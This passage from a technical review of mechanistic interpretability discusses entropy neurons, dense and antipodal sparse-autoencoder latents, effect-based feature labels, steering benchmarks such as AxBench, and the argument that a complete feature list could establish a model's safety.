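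*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) makes a similar comparison between attention sinks and a few entries of the residual stream that become extremely large. Such an entry increases the number that RMSNorm divides by, and a very small learned weight then nearly eliminates the entry itself. If one entry's magnitude is 80% of the vector's length, the other entries come out at 60% of the length they would have had without it, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. Here the normalization's own weights remove the extra part, whereas for an entropy neuron the unembedding does.

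Direct logit attribution misses both entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons. It holds the final scale fixed, which removes most of an entropy neuron's effect in GPT-2, and it leaves out effects that pass through later heads, which is the only way an attention deactivation neuron acts. Researchers can detect entropy neurons by letting the scale change and measuring the entropy of the prediction, and attention deactivation neurons by measuring the length of the later head's output.

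Holding the scale fixed also distorts estimates for other components. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with the direct effect of removing its output from the final vector. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the size of the real effects. In the version without LayerNorm, where no component can change the scale, the error was zero.

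## Whether sparse dictionaries find action components

Researchers noticed entropy neurons because of their unusual weights, and worked out copy suppression by studying a single attention head. Both are slow ways to search a large model. A sparse autoencoder would make the search much easier if its dictionary contained a latent for each such component. Dictionaries often do contain latents for components that act on particular tokens. Bloom and Lin found latents that promote, suppress or partition groups of tokens much as GPT-2's neurons do. It is less clear whether a dictionary would contain a latent for a component that acts on most tokens.

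### What the training objective rewards

SAE training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, so a direction has to add a certain amount to the activation vector before it gets a latent. Suppose that the existing latents leave an error of length $r$ on some token, and that a new latent pointing exactly along this error becomes active with strength $f$. Under the L1 objective given earlier, the token's loss from the error and the new activation is

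$$(r - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This is lowest at $f = r - \lambda/2$. If $r$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the best value of $f$ is zero, so the new latent doesn't reduce the loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general result for an idealized dictionary, showing that no additional latent can reduce the loss once every token's error is below the threshold. In GPT-2, entropy neurons write long vectors, which should easily exceed the threshold. A component that redirects a later attention head might need to write only a short vector, so an SAE could leave it out.

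Sparsity creates a different problem for signals that have a value at every position, such as how far the current token is into its sentence or how uncertain the next-token prediction is, because a latent for one of these signals has to be active much of the time.

The usual sparsity penalty still allows such latents, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2025. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents per token is $\sum_i p_i$. A penalty on this number is therefore the same for one latent that fires on half of all tokens as for 50 latents that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent improves the reconstruction enough, training will keep it.

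Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents at first looked like a sign of failure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs for GPT-2 Small learned many dense latents when 256 or more latents could be active at once, especially at 512. The model's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions in which they vary most, without finding any sparse features. The latents in these SAEs also seemed harder to interpret.

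### Removing the dense directions and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of what the activations contain. They trained a Top-k SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer. They then deleted from the activations the subspace that the SAE's dense latents span, meaning all the vectors that combinations of their directions can produce, and trained a new SAE on what was left.

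The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, the team deleted a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, and many dense latents appeared. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number settled within about 100,000 steps.

The new SAE did not form another set of dense latents from the remaining activations, as it should have if they were purely a by-product of training. They must therefore come from something in the residual stream. But the model may not use it, because reconstructing any direction that varies a lot reduces an SAE's error. Variance alone doesn't seem to explain most dense latents, though. Sun and colleagues found one pair that closely matched the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside even the top five such directions.

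### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are the encoder and decoder vectors. If the cosine is −0.96 for two latents' encoders and −0.95 for their decoders, the score is 0.91. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the team checked and found only opposites. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in both Top-k and JumpReLU SAEs.

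The pairs arise because activations in these SAEs can't be negative, so one latent can move the reconstruction away from the decoder bias in only one direction. Dorrell worked out the best dictionary for a single signal. When $\lambda$ is small, the SAE reconstructs the signal almost perfectly, and the remaining objective is to keep the total activation low.

Suppose a signal takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five equally common tokens. If the bias is at 0, one latent must supply all five values, for a total activation of 10. If the bias is at the median, 2, one latent supplies 1 and 2 for the higher values and an opposite latent supplies 1 and 2 for the lower ones, for a total of 6. For a signal with the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is already 0, so a single latent is best.

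In general, a signal gets one latent if it is above its minimum on less than half of tokens, and a pair of latents if it is above its minimum more often. The pair splits the signal at its median, so neither latent fires on more than half of tokens. Dorrell notes that this fits the dense latents in Gemma, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

An SAE that allowed negative activations would not need pairs. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes one that keeps the activations with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign. One of its latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Dorrell reports that dense pairs disappear in SAEs of this type.

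The pairing is therefore no evidence that the model has two opposing components. It also makes labeling the two latents separately risky, because the switch between them happens at a median over the training text, a value that may play no role in the model's computation. But Dorrell's derivation assumes that the signal is already in the activations, so it explains how a dictionary represents a dense signal but doesn't show whether the model uses it. The derivation also covers only one signal at a time and an L1 penalty, so it is an approximation for the Top-k and JumpReLU dictionaries in which Sun and colleagues found the pairs.

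### What the dense latents do

To find out what dense latents are for, Sun and colleagues examined every layer of Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They sorted the latents into six classes with automated tests:

| Class | What the latents do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
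| Meaningful-word | Respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | These word classes predict firing with a score above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 |
| Context-binding | Follow a topic that differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
| Alphabet | Raise or lower tokens that share a first letter | At least 90 of the 100 most raised or most lowered tokens share it |
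| Null-space | Read directions that hardly affect the logits | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in these directions |
| PCA | Rebuild the direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Position and meaningful-word latents are feature detectors, because a short description of the trigger predicts their activity fairly well. Alphabet latents are action components. For example, latent 13531 in the last layer fires on 15% of tokens, and 97 of the 100 next-token candidates in its list begin with M. These candidates are unrelated to the first letter of the current token. The last layer has 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 are dense. Others are more specific and fire less often. One for tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens.

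Context-binding latents are harder to classify. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and a press conference. The team steered Gemma toward one latent or the other as it continued a text, then asked another language model which latent's passages the continuation resembled. The second model's answer was uncertain in 4.3% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71.1% when they came from other texts.

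This suggests that the direction stands for whatever topic the text has assigned to it. A label based on top passages from many texts would then be vague at best. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that these latents represent a fixed but very abstract property that nobody has managed to name.

The mix of classes changes across layers. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and context-binding latents occur in the middle layers. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, where most of them help control the output. The mix of neuron types changes in a similar way, with prediction and suppression neurons concentrated in the later layers.

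### Latents that read the null space

The null-space latents are the dictionary latents most similar to entropy neurons, which lower confidence by adding length in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Sun and colleagues found these latents by calculating $\alpha_{10}$, the share of each latent's encoder vector that lies in the ten unembedding directions with the smallest singular values. This measure is similar to $\rho$, which is calculated from the output weights of entropy neurons.

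Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.07. In the dictionary for layer 25, 99.6% of latents scored below 0.2. The other 0.4%, roughly 65 latents, are the null-space latents. Three quarters of them are dense, and these make up 40% of the dictionary's dense latents. Alphabet latents make up another 20%.

The usual ways of labeling a latent failed for null-space latents. The texts that activated them didn't explain them, and the tokens they promoted most were typically "under-trained" ones, which a model has hardly learned to use. We would expect this from directions with almost no direct effect on any logit, because their ranking of tokens is close to arbitrary.

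The team therefore measured entropy instead. On 10,000 tokens of web text, they erased the information along a latent's decoder direction by fixing the residual stream's component in that direction at the value set by the decoder bias. They did this for every latent with an $\alpha_{10}$ above 0.3, counting each opposite pair once, and for 50 random latents for comparison.

Some of the null-space latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 had the largest effect. It forms an opposite pair with latent 13748, and their combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, so the direction helps to keep the model less confident as well as tracking its uncertainty.

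When the researchers repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen, the entropy changed much less. Most of the effect therefore passes through the normalization, as it does for the entropy neurons in GPT-2. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after layer 25, so the rest of the effect must come from the direction's small direct contribution to the logits.

This is good evidence that an SAE can contain an action component that works on a large share of tokens. It is weaker evidence that the latent is the right unit, because the ablation erased a whole direction, even on tokens where the latent was inactive. Other null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these carry the signal for attention sinks, which earlier research had linked to the null space.

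### The dispute over penalizing dense latents

Some researchers have tried to train dense latents away. Smith and colleagues added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the firing rate above which the extra term dominates. If $p_0$ is 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens is penalized six times as much as under the ordinary penalty, while one that fires on 1% of tokens is penalized only 10% more.

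The team tested the penalty on dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all the dense latents, made the reconstruction slightly worse, and left the firing rates of the other latents mostly unchanged. Average interpretability stayed the same or improved, as measured by an average that gives more weight to latents that fire often. The researchers preferred this weighting because an unexplained latent that fires on a third of all tokens makes a model's activations harder to read than one that almost never fires.

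However, the interpretability score measured only how well a label predicts when a latent fires. A latent like 14325 would probably score badly even though its effect has a short, accurate description. Removing it could therefore raise the average score while making the dictionary less informative about what the model does.

Smith and colleagues also had doubts about the penalty. They said that dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted, and that the penalty might just split each one into several rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. A reader commented on this part of their work, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, that such splitting could take a dictionary further from the model's real features while improving its interpretability scores. One of the team replied that this was quite plausible. Rajamanoharan later co-authored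 the paper by Sun and colleagues, which argues against penalties of this kind.

Researchers at Anthropic had also tended to assume that dense features were noise. In an informal note from April 2025, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that predicts the MLP outputs of several layers at once. They found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to grammar or tokenization, such as commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. This surprised them because a dictionary with 30 million features was large enough to split these into rarer ones.

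The ten features didn't form opposite pairs. Even the two with the most contrasting meanings, one marking places where a sentence could end and the other places where it probably wouldn't, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that a transcoder's features describe transformations, whereas an SAE's latents rebuild a vector, so there is no reason to expect the same geometry. This fits Dorrell's explanation that the pairs come from how an SAE represents a signal.

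A third option is to keep the dense signals but store them separately. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The channel could capture dense signals before the SAE reconstructed the rest. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%, and probes that used only a few latents became more accurate.

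The model depended heavily on what the channel absorbed. Removing it multiplied the loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which occupy nearly the same space. The dense part of the activations is therefore more than background variation, at least in this layer. Ablating the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the channel multiplied the loss by only 2.9, which suggests that ordinary dictionaries spread the same information over many latents. Moving that information into a channel makes the dictionary tidier but doesn't explain what the 24 dimensions do.

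### The right subspace but perhaps the wrong directions

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Most of their analysis used a single model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity for each layer.

Even a latent that passes one of their tests may not match a direction that the model uses. Suppose a model stores its position in the sentence along one direction and its position in the paragraph along another. A dictionary could learn the sum and difference of these directions and reconstruct the activations just as well. If the signals were rare, training for sparsity would discourage this, because the mixed latents would have to fire whenever either signal was present. But dense signals are present together so often that mixing them reduces sparsity only slightly.

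*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, gives direct evidence of the problem. SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different dense latents that spanned nearly the same subspace. At most one of those sets of latents can match the model's own directions. Sun and colleagues also had trouble separating latents that track sentences from latents that track paragraphs, and suggest that some latents may combine the two. A researcher who steered with such a latent would change both signals.

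## Telling what makes a feature fire from what it causes

Researchers may not recognize an action component even if a dictionary contains one, because most public labels describe only the texts that activate a latent. The null-space latents in Gemma 2 2B are an extreme case, since nothing in the texts that activate them suggests an effect on entropy. More often, a latent gets a plausible label that poorly predicts its effect.

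*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires mainly on text about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. The latent promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both facts. Someone who had seen only the activating texts would probably label it "business competition" and expect amplification to produce more text about business.

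In an earlier study of 29 features related to social biases, Anthropic asked whether the contexts where a feature fires predict its steering effects. Researchers have since tried to measure how often such predictions fail and to determine whether better labels would help.

### Writing a label from the effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two efficient ways to describe a latent by its effect. VocabProj applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the latent's decoder direction. It gives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to a language model, which writes the label. TokenChange runs 32 short passages through the model with the latent held at a high value, and bases the label on the tokens whose logits change most. Unlike VocabProj, it captures effects that pass through later layers.

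The team compared these labels with the usual ones, which are based on texts that activate the latent. To test how well a label described what activates a latent, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate it according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five.

The researchers tested how well the label described the latent's effect by amplifying the latent while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random latents. Another language model then picked which of the three sets of continuations best matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

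For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the usual labels led to the right set 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj labels. The usual labels did better on the trigger test. This pattern held across GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, for neurons as well as latents, and the gaps sometimes reached 15 to 30 points.

Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, predicting what triggers a feature and predicting what it causes. In Gemma, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. For latents in the residual stream, the best combined labels passed each test about two thirds of the time.

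The team also compared the usual label with the VocabProj label for 100 latents and judged the two similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the labels described different aspects of the latent that made sense together, such as business and war. In another 23%, the VocabProj label named a broader concept than the usual one, and in 13% the two had no clear relation. The sample included only latents whose labels had passed both tests, so these figures show how often two accurate labels differ, not how often the usual labels are wrong.

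Effect labels can also help researchers find what makes a latent fire. In some Gemma dictionaries, up to 29% of latents were "dead", meaning that they had never fired on the text researchers had searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used token lists from VocabProj and TokenChange to write prompts for 1,850 of these latents, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the activated latents fired on a two-token prompt, made up of a start-of-text marker and one token from the lists, so it is unclear whether they would ever fire on ordinary text.

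Labels of this kind are also limited because they describe effects only in terms of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish the tokens a latent promotes from those it suppresses, so a latent that suppresses years could still be labeled "years".

### Input scores and output scores

Researchers who want to steer a model don't necessarily need a better label for every latent. They may only need to know which latents have a predictable effect on the output. For this purpose, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* defines two scores. Arad and colleagues first apply the unembedding to a latent's decoder direction and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens, $\ell$. They also collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent, and note the token in each where it is most active. If $T$ is this collection of tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

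$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the latent strongly amplified. In each run, they take the token from $\ell$ that the model ranks highest. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

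For example, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the highest-ranked token in $\ell$ normally has rank 5,000 and a probability of 0.00001. If amplifying the latent raises a token in $\ell$ to rank 1 and its probability to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Very few latents scored high on both. Liu and Deng found a similar shift from early to late layers when they compared encoder and decoder vectors.

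Two latents in Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had little visible effect on how the model continued "She saw a" until, at high strength, the model kept repeating "school". Amplifying the latent seems to have affected the model as if it had just read "primary", after which "school" is a likely word. The other latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

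Latents that score high on both tests can behave like the "primary" latent. For one of them, the top token is "contact", but steering makes the model write "lenses", which tends to come after "contact". A label such as "contact" would describe this latent's trigger well, but not the effect of amplifying it.

A latent with a low output score may still be an action component, because the score is high only for latents that promote their own top tokens. A latent that suppresses years, changes the model's confidence or redirects a later attention head would probably get a low score. Similarly, a latent that reliably fires at the end of a sentence would have an input score near zero unless it also promoted punctuation. The low scores in the middle layers could therefore come from latents whose triggers or effects involve no particular tokens.

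To see whether the output score helps with steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's top tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 without selection to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score above 0.9. Selecting the same number of latents at random made no difference. Part of this gain follows from the selection method, because the output score already measures whether amplifying the latent promotes the same tokens. A test in which a separate judge decides whether a concept appears in the text is more informative.

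### The dispute over steering with dictionaries

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had set up such a test. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B from the public labels of SAE latents. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

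$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0. This scoring penalizes methods that insert the concept but ruin the answer.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects the concept in text. They used the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

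| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Steering with it worked better than steering with the SAE latents, and prompting worked much better than either.

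The results for the other methods show that detection has little to do with steering. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept, instead of by their public labels, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Evidently, a direction can separate texts with a concept from texts without it and still not make the model write about the concept.

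Wu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of SAEs at least partly to the labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues attribute it to the choice of latents. They repeated the test on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Their steering scores were 0.546 and 0.470, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same layers.

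However, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 even without selecting latents. They suggest that sampling different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. Selection raised their own scores by about 86% in one layer and 21% in the other. The selected latents also cover only some of the concepts, whereas the scores for other methods are averages over all of them. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers, roughly twice the best SAE result.

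Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts in which the latent was often active, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these latents was about as effective as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored about 0.6 on AxBench for this model. Steering was still worse than prompting, which also improved with the new labels. With 100 random latents and their public labels, steering worked about as poorly as in the original study.

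The new labels were based on when the latents fired, yet they predicted the effects of steering well, which complicates the view that activations are a poor guide to effects. Jørgensen and Hansen also required a minimal output score, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. This surprised them because a latent's correlation with a topic doesn't guarantee an effect on it.

One possible explanation is that triggers and effects are more likely to agree for broad topics such as sports than for single words. A text about baseball usually stays on that topic, but the word "primary" is rarely followed by another "primary". The selection was also strict, so the result applies to the clearest matches in each forum, not to a typical latent.

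Some steering methods rank latents by how differently they activate on two sets of text, such as toxic and non-toxic passages, and then combine the highest-ranked ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that the highest-ranked latents are not always the best choice. They combined the top 50 with 50 chosen at random from those ranked between 50 and 150, and some of the resulting sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the top 100 did.

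They suspect that the dictionary often splits one concept among several similar latents, some of which rank low despite being useful for steering. Adding latents whose directions are similar to those of the top-ranked ones usually improved the results, though often by only one or two percentage points. The largest improvement in Llama 2 7B was in making text less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

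SAE methods also did better in this study than AxBench's results would suggest. On a sentiment task in Llama 2 7B, four methods that used SAEs succeeded between 45% and 66% of the time, compared with 45% for the difference in means of the model's own activations. But in Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means did slightly better than all four original SAE methods on questions where the prompt contradicted the model's stored knowledge.

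How easily a latent steers the model may also depend on the other latents in its dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the arrangement of decoder directions partly predicts how strongly researchers must amplify a latent to get a fixed effect, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in magnitude. The useful measurements included how many other decoder directions lie nearby and how close the nearest one is, neither of which measures the latent's meaning.

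The low AxBench scores are therefore weak evidence that dictionaries lack directions that affect the output. Better labels and better selection both raised the scores without a new SAE. The later results show that some latents have strong and predictable effects, but these are mostly latents that researchers selected for such effects. Prompting remains the better method for someone who only wants to change what a model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for production.

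### Two features for "green"

Even labels that use both activating texts and promoted tokens may fail to distinguish features with different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied this problem in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026. They used a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary in which Chen and Batson had examined dense features.

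In one experiment, a model answered "Green" when asked for the color of grass in one word. Two features, A and B, in similar middle layers were active on the same token of the prompt. Both fired on text about the color green, especially in computer code, and promoted tokens for "green". Inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting A left it unchanged.

The researchers saw the difference when they looked at which later features each one affects. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colors on web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". If feature A is about green as a hex code, it should affect the answer when the model is asked for that code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, steering negatively with feature A changed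 the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To find these connections, they started from virtual weights. Suppose feature $i$ writes to the residual stream and a later feature $j$ reads from it. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ measures how strongly the direction that $i$ writes matches the direction that $j$ reads. A large weight doesn't mean that the connection matters in practice, because the two features may never be active in the same text. The researchers therefore used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which adjusts the weight for how the features fire together:

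$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of features $i$ and $j$, and the averages are taken over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of feature $i$, with each position weighted by the activation of feature $j$.

For example, suppose feature $j$ has an activation of 2 at two positions and is otherwise inactive. If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 at one of those positions and 0 at the other, the fraction is $(3 \times 2 + 0 \times 2)/(2 + 2) = 1.5$. A virtual weight of 0.2 then gives a TWERA of 0.3. If another feature has a virtual weight of 0.8 but is inactive at both positions, its TWERA is 0.

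This adjustment handles suppression poorly. If one feature completely prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero even though the connection matters. Ranking connections by TWERA can therefore miss some of the most important effects of an action component.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether the connections help to predict steering effects in other cases. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions. In each group, negative steering with only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers repeated the test with the candidates in different orders. For a group of $n$ candidates, the normalized rank of the correct one is

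$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{n - 1}$$

A score of 0 means that the model always put the correct feature first. Ranking at random would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, the ranking was hardly better than chance. Adding the promoted tokens made little difference, while adding the downstream features helped more. With all the information, the score was 0.355, which is only 29% of the way from random to perfect ranking. In a group of five, that corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, compared with 3 for random guessing.

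The groups consisted of features that are hard to tell apart, so the usual descriptions probably do better on an ordinary sample of features. Ten groups are also too few to measure the improvement precisely. Still, lookalike features are a practical problem when looking for the cause of a behavior, and the same study reports a case involving features related to "desperation".

### Effects that the model doesn't normally use

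Suppose a researcher amplifies a latent and the model writes about war. This shows that adding enough of the latent's direction can cause the model to write about war, but not that the latent is responsible when the model does so without intervention. The latent might be inactive in those texts, in which case it contributes nothing to them.

Steering also pushes activations far beyond their usual range. For the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the most active latent's activation to the latent they were testing. A later neuron that doesn't respond to the latent at normal strength might respond at ten times that strength. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method they tested, answers followed the instruction less well as steering became stronger, which suggests that strong steering also disrupts other computations.

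Steering may act partly through connections that have no role in normal text. Because directions overlap in superposition, features can end up with strong connections that are useless or harmful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows this in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favors "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other components normally outweigh this connection, so it has little effect on the prediction.

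Many connections in this model have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. The study didn't involve steering, but its results suggest how steering could mislead. Amplifying a component enough to overcome the opposing effects of other components might make the model produce a word that the component never helps to produce in normal text.

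The experiment with the two green features provides better evidence of how the model normally uses them than amplification on a neutral prompt does. Both features were already active when the model answered the question about grass, and the researchers inhibited them. But in the ranking test, they multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number, which does more than remove the feature. If a feature's activation is 4 and the factor is −2, the intervention subtracts 12 units of the feature's direction, while removing the feature would subtract only 4. Any change in the answer could be due to the extra 8 units.

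A more direct test would be to set the activation to zero in texts where the feature is naturally active. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the feature in those texts. If it doesn't, self-repair may have hidden the loss, or a similar feature may have had the same effect.

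## The argument that a complete list of features would explain a model

Steering experiments examine latents one at a time or in small groups. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model, so that someone could check the list for anything dangerous.

### How a list of features could establish safety

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage, Hume and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features could help show that it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't show this, because a model may later receive inputs unlike any in the test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. But if everything a model does is some combination of its features, checking every feature would cover all of these texts.

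The argument has three premises:

1. The model represents everything that matters to its behavior explicitly, as directions in its activations.
2. Each direction has a meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the model.
3. A large enough dictionary contains all of these directions.

If all three are true, a researcher could go through the dictionary and find out what the model might do. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this "enumerative safety" and describes it as "an ambitious dream". In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah calls a similar idea "vague, highly speculative".

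Elhage and colleagues saw that a list of labels would not be quite enough, because a safe model would have features for deception, just as it would for fraud. They suggested that researchers might instead show that these features play no part in certain circuits. That claim is about what the features affect, so even this early version of the argument requires more than a description of when each feature is active.

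In his 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith argues against the first two premises. He isn't sure that any individual researcher firmly believes them, but thinks many research plans and methods depend on them.

### Strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features as directions. Smith distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of a network's features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all are. Enumerative safety depends on the strong form, because a dictionary of directions would omit any feature that isn't a direction.

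The weak form has strong support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for many properties, including sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that Beaglehole and colleagues extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models.

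Researchers have also found exceptions. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models arrange the numbers they use for two-digit addition in a spiral. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map can take the representation of a country to that of its capital, but researchers found no such map from companies to their chief executives, even though models can learn both kinds of fact well. The maps tend to exist for pairs that often appear together in the training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

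Some apparent exceptions may come from looking for the wrong feature. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. When researchers trained the probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. Researchers could also add circles, such as the circle of weekdays, to their list of features once they knew to look for them, so circles are less of a problem for enumerative safety than they may seem.

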